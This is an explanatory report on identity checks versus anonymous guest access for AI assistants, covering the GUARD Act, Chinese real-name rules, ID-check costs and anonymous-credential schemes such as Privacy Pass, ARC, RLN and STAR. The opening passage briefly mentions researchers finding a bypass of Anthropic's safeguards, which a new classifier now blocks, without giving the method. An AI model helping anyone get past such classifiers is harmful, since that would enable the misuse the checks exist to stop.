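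The researchers who found the bypass worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, so their finding doesn't show that anonymity caused the problem. Anthropic solved the problem by training a new classifier, not by checking nationality. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, regardless of who is asking, but it also flags honest programmers' ordinary coding requests more often.

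A provider that had already collected everyone's passport could have kept serving Americans during those 18 days, but it would have needed to hold passport data on hundreds of millions of people for an order that might never come. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested a more limited response, advising AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Most would only need to have a check ready for the few features that a government is likely to restrict.

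### What the GUARD Act would require

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, could have ended guest access in the United States. Section 5(a) of the original text would have required companies to make every AI chatbot user create an account, and to verify each user's age with more than a typed-in birth date.

The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote this section. The version it reported on 11 May 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires accounts only for "AI companions". To count as one, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show affection, respond to emotional disclosures, or have a lasting persona and present itself as a character or a sentient or social being.

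Biometric Update described the House and Senate bills as requiring accounts for every AI chatbot, which matches the original Senate text but not the amended one.

Under the amended bill, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the user proved they were an adult, and then block minors completely. Companies could accept a government ID, or rely on an age that a bank, app store or device maker had already checked against one. They couldn't share or sell the data, and could keep it only as long as they reasonably needed it.

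An ordinary assistant might still fall under the definition. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce is making an emotional disclosure, and a chatbot that remembers it for months could seem to be simulating a relationship. Guest chat is less likely to qualify because it keeps no lasting history. A cautious company might therefore respond to the bill by keeping guest chat and restricting memory.

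The bill passed the committee unanimously but was still waiting for a vote in the full Senate at the end of June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

### The wider child-safety bills

The House of Representatives passed a separate package of child-safety bills on 29 June. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced its own package, which would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage their children's use of chatbots. Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) explained that the main dispute is whether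 technology companies should have a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, which senators want and the House left out.

Family accounts don't block guest access, so a child who reaches the time limit on a supervised account could open a private window and carry on as a guest. This could make family accounts much less useful. A provider that takes them seriously might have to restrict guest chat or find another way to recognise children.

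Supporters of these bills have serious reasons. The findings in the GUARD Act include grooming, self-harm and chatbots that manipulate children's emotions. Senator John Curtis, who sponsored another chatbot bill, argued that parents deserve confidence that AI tools aren't encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). An account also lets the company record that a user is a child, so it doesn't have to find out again in every conversation.

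### China's real-name duties

China's regulations on "deep synthesis", a legal category that includes AI-generated text and images, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or national ID number, and forbid them from letting unverified users publish content. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rules require identity checks for chats that are never published.

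People in China have to show ID to get a SIM card, so the authorities can trace a phone number to a legal name even if the AI company never sees an ID. Verifying a user's number by text message would reveal much less in a country where people can buy SIM cards anonymously. An international provider that applies one sign-up rule everywhere therefore has stronger identity checks in some countries than in others.

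It is unknown whether the Chinese rule reduces misuse of assistants. The complaint about people registering DeepSeek accounts in bulk suggests the rule hasn't stopped duplicate accounts, though people outside China may have registered some of them.

### Objections on privacy, exclusion and accountability

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that narrowing the GUARD Act addressed some of EFF's broadest concerns, but it still opposes the Act. EFF argues that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others will give up a lawful service rather than hand over such sensitive information. It also expects companies to block more people than the law requires, because the definition is vague and the maximum fine for some offences has risen from $100,000 to $250,000.

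ITIF mainly objects that the bill bans children from AI companions even when their parents approve. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would switch it on once, when setting up a child's phone or computer, and the device would then send apps and websites a signal that the user is under age. Adults wouldn't have to prove anything, and companies wouldn't have to collect any more personal data.

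The flag would work with guest access, since the signal comes from the device, not an account. But it would miss children whose parents never switch it on and those who borrow someone else's device. An age check covers those children better but burdens adults much more. The choice depends on the feature. A flag seems a sensible minimum for homework help, while sexual role play may justify an age check.

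Parental controls have critics too. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill, would let parents set time limits and privacy settings. ITIF's Ambrose praises it for respecting differences between families, but EFF's Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that it imposes a single approach on all of them.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is more concerned with who controls the highest levels of access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access, but asks who sets the tiers, whether they publish their criteria, and what people can do if they are refused. It also warns that suddenly shutting out other countries will push them towards building their own models or using Chinese open-weight ones. That would put more use beyond any provider's monitoring.

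RUSI suggests borrowing old principles from computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. For an assistant, this would mean approving a hospital's security team for the tools it needs to test the hospital's systems, and reviewing that approval after, say, a year. OpenAI already follows part of this advice. Approved users have to switch Daybreak on before it relaxes any safeguards, and they may use it only on systems they are authorised to test. However, OpenAI discloses little about why it refuses applicants.

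### Borrowed identities and intermediaries

The person who passes an ID check may not be the one who uses the account. In the thread about failed verifications on OpenAI's forum, one developer passed by inviting a second account to join the organisation and verifying with that account. The developer was probably honest, but someone else could use the same method by paying a stranger to complete the check.

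The more valuable a feature is, the bigger a problem borrowing becomes. In the earlier example, an operator who needed 5,000 verified accounts at $5 each would pay $25,000. An extortionist needs only one account, and would pay $500 for it if the attack might bring in $50,000. An ID check therefore works best against bulk misuse, although people usually propose it for the most dangerous features.

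If borrowing reduces the share of misusers stopped by the vulnerability tool's check from 50% to 5%, the check stops ten people instead of 100, and it is justified only if each of them would otherwise have done at least $250,000 of harm. A hardware key makes borrowing harder, because the lender has to post the key to the borrower or stay involved. Vetting an organisation helps more, since the organisation has a contract and a reputation to lose.

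But an organisation can also act as an intermediary. OpenAI forbids Daybreak's ordinary members from reselling it or building it into products for customers, but allows approved partners to bring its cyber models into their own security products and services. The partner then decides who the end users are, and OpenAI may know them only by whatever identifier the partner sends. This is reasonable if partners check their customers about as carefully as OpenAI would, and if OpenAI can cut off one customer without cutting off the whole partner.

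### Data breaches and wrongful refusals

Identity checks can create large collections of data that can then be stolen, as happened with 35 million people's details in South Korea. Anthropic reduces the risk by not keeping copies of IDs, but the images remain with Persona, which also serves other companies. Data can also leak in more ordinary ways. On OpenAI's forum, the person whose three IDs had failed reported emailing a passport picture to customer support, and another user warned people not to do this.

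Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of having all the IDs it holds stolen, and each stolen ID costs its owner $50. The expected loss would be $5 million a year if the company had checked 10 million users, but $10,000 if it had checked only the 20,000 who want the vulnerability tool. Deleting images soon after the check would reduce both figures.

Wrongful refusals are also easier to handle when fewer people need a check. If 2% of honest applicants fail, a check on 10 million people produces 200,000 failures. Reviewing them at half an hour each would occupy about 50 full-time staff for a year. A check on 20,000 people produces 400 failures, which one person could review in five weeks. At that scale, a rule that prevents support staff from overriding a wrong result is hard to justify.

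People can lose access because of the provider's mistake rather than their own. OpenAI discovered a technical error in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited people to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. They could keep working in ordinary ChatGPT, under its standard safeguards. If OpenAI had required the same check for the whole assistant, they would have lost ChatGPT too.

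## Enforcing limits without learning who the user is

To enforce a rate limit, a provider only needs to know that a user has some allowance left, and an ID check reveals far more than that. An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves one fact about a user, such as a remaining allowance, without revealing who the user is. The idea goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum. According to OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification*, he imagined people using a single digital wallet to deal with many organisations and staying anonymous even if the organisations colluded.

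Anonymous credentials let a service cap what each person does, as their supporters claim. Supporters also claim that a service can use them to exclude people who break its rules, but this works only if it is hard to get a second credential.

### Blind signatures and Privacy Pass

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power of 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3, which gives back the original number.

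A user who wants a signature on the number 5 picks a random blinding number, say 2, and goes through these steps:

1. The user multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, or 7 modulo 33, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer raises 7 to the power of 7, which gives 28, and sends that back.
3. The user divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14.
4. Anyone can now check that 14³ is 5 modulo 33, so 14 is a valid signature on 5.

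The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but the finished token consists of 5 and 14. If another user had sent the issuer a 10, the token could equally be that user's, because a blinding number of 29 turns 5 into 10. Every request the issuer has signed fits every token this way, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the issuer match them. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long, so nobody can work out the secret number and forge signatures.

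Privacy Pass is a standard that uses this method to control access to websites. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes three roles. An attester, such as a service where the user has an account, vouches for the user and decides how many tokens they may have. An issuer signs the tokens blind. The website accepts a token if the signature is valid and nobody has spent that token there before.

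An assistant's provider could play all three roles. It might give each account with a verified phone number 20 tokens a day, then let people chat without logging in if they hand over one token per message. The provider would know who had collected tokens and that each message came from one of those people, but not which one.

Timing can link a token to the person who collected it. If only one person collects tokens at 9:00 and someone spends one at 9:01, the provider can guess that they are probably the same person. Collecting tokens long before using them reduces this risk. The user also has to trust the software that does the blinding. A provider's web page could keep a copy of the blinding number, so the credential is safer in a browser or operating system that the provider doesn't control.

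### Credentials for many requests

Single-use tokens are simple, but each one adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when the issuer signs it, and a website can't cancel tokens that someone misusing it has already collected. Cloudflare has tested two newer designs that address these problems.

With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), the issuer signs once and the user can then make up to a fixed number of unlinkable requests. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing one credential for 1,000 requests took the server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the quickest kind. Checking each request took 0.74 milliseconds with an ARC and 0.06 with a single-use token. An ARC still can't be cancelled individually.

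Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a balance that is hidden from the server. For each request, the user provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balance is large enough and reveals nothing else. The server then subtracts the credits for that request and issues a new token. If a request is clearly part of an attack, the server can lock the user out by refusing to issue the next token.

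Cloudflare points out that an attack may become visible only across many requests, and suggests deducting more credits for suspicious ones. This could recover some of the benefit of counting flags for each user. Suppose every user starts the day with three strikes and loses one each time the classifier flags a conversation. Users would lose access after their third flag, the same rule that raised precision from under 1% to 99% in the earlier example. The provider still couldn't tell which conversations came from the same user.

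But the novelists and security staff who often set off the classifier would lose access too, and no reviewer could clear them by reading their conversations together. Someone misusing the assistant who had a second credential would start again with another allowance of three strikes.

### A secret that leaks when someone cheats

A rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) makes users reveal a secret if they exceed their limit. Each user has a secret number, *a*₀, and each permitted request has a numbered slot. For every slot, the user's software derives another number, *a*₁, from the secret and the slot number. Together they define a line:

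*y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*

The software calculates *x* from the text of the message, so different messages almost always have different values of *x*. The user then reveals the point (*x*, *y*) with the message.

For example, suppose a user has *a*₀ = 7 and *a*₁ = 3, with arithmetic modulo 11. If the first message has *x* = 2, then *y* is 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so the user reveals the point (2, 2). This gives no information about the secret, because for each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one line passes through that point.

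Now the user cheats by sending a different message in the same slot. If it has *x* = 5, then *y* is 7 + 15 = 22, or 0 modulo 11, and the user reveals (5, 0). Two points fix the line. Its slope is

(0 − 2) / (5 − 2) = −2/3 = 3 modulo 11

because 3 × 3 = 9, which is the same as −2 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, or 7.

Honest users are safe because the slope changes with every slot. If the same user's next slot has a slope of 5 and the message has *x* = 4, the point is (4, 5). Anyone who drew a line through (2, 2) and (4, 5) would get the wrong secret, 10.

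The server also needs to detect when two requests use the same slot, so each request carries a nullifier, a code calculated from *a*₁ that repeats only if the user reuses the slot. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user is registered and that the point lies on the right line, since otherwise a cheat could send random points. If the connection drops and the user resends the same message, the point is the same, so the server still can't work out the secret.

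The secret that a user reveals by exceeding the limit could unlock a deposit, which the user then loses, or let the service remove that user from its list without learning who they are. But this punishes only people who exceed the limit. Someone who asks for help with ransomware in an unused slot reveals only one point, which isn't enough to recover the secret.

### Prepaid credits for AI services

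*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, applies this method to paid AI services. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that would hold the money.) In one example, a user deposits $100 in digital currency and sends 500 prompts. The AI company is sure of payment for each prompt but can't link the prompts to the depositor or to each other.

The cost of a reply depends on its length, so each request reserves a maximum cost, *C*, and the server refunds what it doesn't use. If *D* is the deposit and *R* the total of past refunds, a user who has already sent *i* requests must prove that

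(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

without revealing *i* or *R*. With a deposit of $100 and a maximum of 50 cents, the user could send 200 requests if there were no refunds. If the average reply costs 20 cents, the refunds stretch this to 498.

A second deposit, the policy stake, covers misuse such as asking for instructions to build a weapon. The company can destroy the stake but can't keep it, so it gains nothing by accusing people falsely. It also has to record each penalty publicly, so outsiders can see how often it penalizes users.

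The post doesn't explain how the system finds the right stake if nobody can link a violating request to a deposit. Users might have to prove with each new request that none of their earlier requests is on a public list of violations. False accusations would be common if the company relied on a single flag, since under 1% of flags were correct in the earlier base-rate example. A misuser who loses a $20 stake can deposit another $20 from a new address, so the penalty costs them money but doesn't keep them out.

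### Leaks from refunds and timing

Commenters on *ZK API Usage Credits* raised several objections. omarespejel, a former machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that the server could link requests using the size of each refund, the length of each reply and how long the model took to start answering. Over many requests, it could use this information to sort them into groups that probably belong to the same user.

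Timing had already caused a similar leak in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. vLLM stored its processing of recent prompts to save work, so a new prompt with the same opening got a faster reply. An observer could time the replies and tell almost perfectly whether two requests shared an opening of only eight tokens (fragments of text). The developers fixed that leak, but omarespejel expects others wherever users share stored work.

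He suggested selling replies in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, at a fixed price each. There would be no refunds to compare, and the company couldn't cheat anonymous users by refunding too little. He estimated that people would pay 20–40% more because they wouldn't use all the tokens they bought.

Crapis and Buterin also outlined a version that keeps one encrypted total of a user's refunds. A reader, omarespejel, showed with a simulation that the server could recognise this total when the user sent it back, and so link each user's requests. This was a serious flaw because the system was meant to prevent linking, and omarespejel found it only because the design was public. Crapis responded by adding a step that disguises the total each time.

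Another reader asked what would stop users from revealing their own secret to take back the deposit before the company collected its payment. A waiting period before anyone can claim a deposit might solve this. Others doubted that the system had a market, because people who badly need privacy can run their own models and because prompts reveal who users are anyway. One defender replied that hiding the payment and hiding the content are separate problems. That is fair, but it means anonymous payment alone gives less privacy than users may expect.

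The most useful comment for guest access was that deposits suit free services better than paid ones. A company that charges for every request has little reason to fear spam. A free service could allow a modest number of requests per deposit and return the money later, so spammers would have to tie up a large sum. This would still exclude people with no spare money or no digital currency, including many of the people guest access is meant to reach.

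### STAR and secure hardware

*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) replaces the zero-knowledge proofs with secure hardware. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the server's owner can't read. Users can check remotely which program is running there.

When a user registers, the service checks their identity and the protected program gives them a credential containing a random ID. The service never sees this ID. For each request, the user encrypts the credential, the current time window and a counter, and only the protected program can decrypt them. It checks that the counter is below the limit, then gives the service a code:

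*h* = Hash(time window, counter, ID)

Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the ID. The service refuses any code it has already seen in that window. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, the default in the researchers' prototype, each user can produce 100 different codes, and the service can't tell which codes came from the same user.

The protected program doesn't keep a count for each user, because the server's owner might work out who was active by watching which part of memory the program read. The researchers tested their code for revealing memory-access patterns and found none that mattered.

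| System | Time to check a request | Requests per second on one processor core |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.07 milliseconds | 13,900 |
| ARC | 2.03 milliseconds | 493 |
| Scrappy, an earlier system | 5.41 milliseconds | 185 |

These figures come from the same rented server, but Cloudflare measured 0.74 milliseconds for ARC with different software, so STAR's lead may be smaller than the table suggests. The lead also matters less for an assistant than for an ordinary website. If the assistant in the earlier examples handles 10 million conversations a day with ten messages each, it receives about 1,160 messages a second on average. ARC could check them on three cores, which is very little computing compared with running the model. STAR's speed matters most when an attacker floods a service with connections, the main problem Akama and colleagues set out to solve.

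STAR's privacy depends on the hardware, and the study leaves out physical attacks on it. The study also assumes that something else stops people from registering twice and prevents tracking by network address. The protocol has no step for banning a user.

### Unlinkable inference

Ken Liu of Stanford University and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan have built a chat service that uses blind signatures. They described their approach, "unlinkable inference" (inference means running a trained model to get an answer), in February 2026. Their app, OA Chat, gets blind-signed tickets and hands them to a server called a station, according to the Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station*. The station checks the tickets without learning who the user is and returns a temporary access key, which the app uses to send prompts through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers'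 models.

Each session gets a new key. A provider that receives 100 requests under different keys therefore can't tell whether they came from 100 people or one, according to the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat*. This is good for privacy, but it removes the information a provider needs to count a user's flags or notice someone trying again after a refusal.

The provider still reads the prompts. In Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu distinguishes two kinds of sensitive prompt. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so that question is harmless if nobody knows who asked it. But someone who pastes in a CV and then has an hour of therapy with the chatbot is identifiable no matter what the app hides. Software that identifies authors by their writing style makes the first kind of prompt less safe too.

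Network addresses and timing can also reveal who a user is, and no credential can prevent that. Liao (2025), in *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, proposes sending prompts through a mix network, a chain of servers that delays and shuffles messages of equal size so that an observer can't follow any of them. Liao estimated the extra delay and traffic in theory but did not measure them on a running service.

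Misuse through a station creates the same difficulty as misuse through Duck.ai. The provider can cancel one key, but the user can get another with the next ticket. If the provider blocks the station's OpenRouter account, it also shuts out all the station's honest users.

### Personhood credentials

All these systems depend on stopping people from registering repeatedly. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each issuer would give a person only one credential, which proves that its holder is a real person. The 32 authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, which both run assistants.

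The issuer could be a government that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, or a private organisation that relies on biometrics or on people vouching for each other. The issuer may know the holder's name but can't see where the holder uses the credential. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, so services can't match their records even if they and the issuer collude.

A person banned for breaking a service's rules can't sign up again with the same credential. But the proposal allows several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets online. With five issuers, a banned user could come back four times. Credentials would still limit repeat accounts far better than phone numbers, which cost 20 cents each. The operator who wanted 100,000 messages a day from an assistant that allows 20 per user would need 5,000 accounts, and therefore five credentials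 from each of 1,000 real people instead of a batch of SIM cards.

The operator might pay people to lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets one credential verify any number of accounts. They recommend that credentials expire or require regular checks, but regular checks are a burden, especially for older people and others who are less comfortable with technology.

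Each way of issuing credentials also leaves some people out. A system based on tax numbers excludes people without a tax number, such as some migrants, and one based on biometrics excludes people who won't provide a scan. Adding issuers lets more people in but also gives each misuser more chances to get extra credentials, so a provider can't both include everyone and strictly limit each person to one credential.

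A credential based on the device excludes different people. Apple has offered Private Access Tokens, its version of Privacy Pass, since 2022. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that they require proof that the device's manufacturer is in overall control of it. People who install their own operating system can't provide that proof. Mozilla has an interest here because its browser competes with Apple's, but it also credits the tokens with showing that anonymous rate limits are useful to websites.

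### Limits, bans and investigations

| System | Caps use | Excludes a misuser | Links a user's conversations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Yes | No | No | In wide use on websites |
| ARC | Yes | Not by itself | No | Draft standard |
| ACT | Yes | Yes, until the user gets a new credential | No, but can keep a hidden tally | Draft standard and a demonstration |
| Crapis and Buterin's credits | Yes | Destroys a deposit | No | Proposal; another team has built a partial demonstration |
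| STAR | Yes | No | No | Open-source prototype |
| OA Chat | Yes, by number of tickets | Only for one session | Only within one session | Running, as a research project |
| Personhood credentials | Yes | Yes, up to the number of issuers | Within one service, if it uses a lasting pseudonym | Mostly proposed |

Every system in the table can limit use at least as well as a cookie can, and much better if credentials are scarce. The systems are less effective at enforcing bans. If anyone can get a new credential with a throwaway email address, a banned user can return within a few minutes.

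Detection suffers most because investigators can't gather one user's conversations the way Anthropic did with the 29 accounts producing fake news in Bengali. The model can still refuse a request, and a classifier can still scan it. This loss of detection is intentional. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes using ARC to let websites limit automated visitors without identifying them. The April version of the IETF draft states that the system doesn't support lists of banned users or auditing of what a bot has done.

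Tracing a user becomes even harder. If someone plans an attack on a school, the provider may have only the text, a time and a network address, which the user may have hidden. Blazy and Mallordy (2025) propose a compromise for anonymous social networks, in which the system reveals a user's identity only after an authority has confirmed a set number of abuse reports. People who receive abuse on a social network can report it, but nobody except the provider sees a user's private chat with an assistant, so the provider's own staff would have to make the reports. The safeguard would then depend on the authority being independent enough to reject them.

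Only the oldest and simplest of these systems operates on a large scale. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on the Cryptography Engineering blog, describes Privacy Pass as the most widely deployed standard of its kind. Cloudflare has used it since 2019, and it now handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). These tokens mostly let people skip puzzles on websites, which is a much easier job than monitoring an assistant.

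OA Chat shows that blind signatures can work for frontier models, but in May 2026 its creators described themselves as two students doing research and said a university was paying for the prompts. Identity-checking companies are also taking up the idea. Persona, which checks IDs for Anthropic, has developed an age check that it can bill for without being able to tell which website requested it (Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026)). An assistant could use a similar check to keep children out of sexual role play without learning any adult's name. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as an existing system similar to personhood credentials.

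### A pseudonym that lasts for a month

A provider can restore some monitoring by letting users keep the same pseudonym for a while. The user's software could calculate the pseudonym from the name of the service, the current month and a secret in the credential, and prove that the calculation was correct. STAR could produce such a pseudonym if the provider made the time window a month long and left out the counter.

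How long a pseudonym lasts affects how much misuse monitoring it restores and how much privacy the user loses. The table is based on a hypothetical user who has 60 conversations a month and reveals their name in one of them.

| Pseudonym lasts for | A ban lasts | Conversations the name exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Until the next conversation | 1 |
| One month | Until the end of the month | Up to 60 |
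| As long as the credential, at one service | As long as the credential | 720 after a year |

With a monthly pseudonym, the provider can count flags, notice someone rewording a refused request and connect a dozen innocent-looking questions asked over a fortnight. If a novelist's chats are flagged, it can clear the novelist once a month instead of every day. But it can't easily follow misuse that lasts longer than a month. The two months of chats in the Brazilian case would have fallen under at least two pseudonyms, each with a shorter and perhaps less alarming record.

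A ban would last about 15 days on average if the provider caught people at random points in the month. To make bans last longer, the provider could require users to prove each month that their previous pseudonym wasn't on the banned list, without revealing which one it was. Honest users would give up no more privacy, but the system would be more complicated and mistaken bans would last longer.

Users lose privacy for a whole month of conversations if they identify themselves in one careless message, or if a program like the one Pham and colleagues tested recognises who wrote any one of those conversations.

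For the pseudonym to protect anyone, all users should change theirs on the same day. Otherwise, the provider could match a pseudonym that disappears with one that appears an hour later. The provider would also have to delete network addresses quickly and stop using long-lasting cookies, such as OpenAI's "oai-did", which could link a user's pseudonym from one month to the next.

A pseudonym that lasts as long as the credential gives the provider nearly everything an ordinary account does. It is still more private than an account with a phone number, because the provider never gets the number and can't compare records with other companies. It may also be harder to replace if the credential is scarce. A lasting pseudonym may be enough for someone who only wants to keep a question about debt or a violent partner separate from their name, but it would be a poor choice for someone who fears that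 the provider or a court will one day read the whole history.

No frontier assistant is known to offer pseudonyms of this kind. The closest working effort is at OONI, whose volunteers run software that detects internet censorship. OONI wants to recognise unreliable contributors without identifying people who may be at risk from their governments, and it needs pseudonyms that depend on the network a volunteer is using. It found that no existing system met all its requirements without significant compromises, so it began building its own with cryptographers from the University of Waterloo and the Tor Project. An assistant's provider would probably also have to build its own system.
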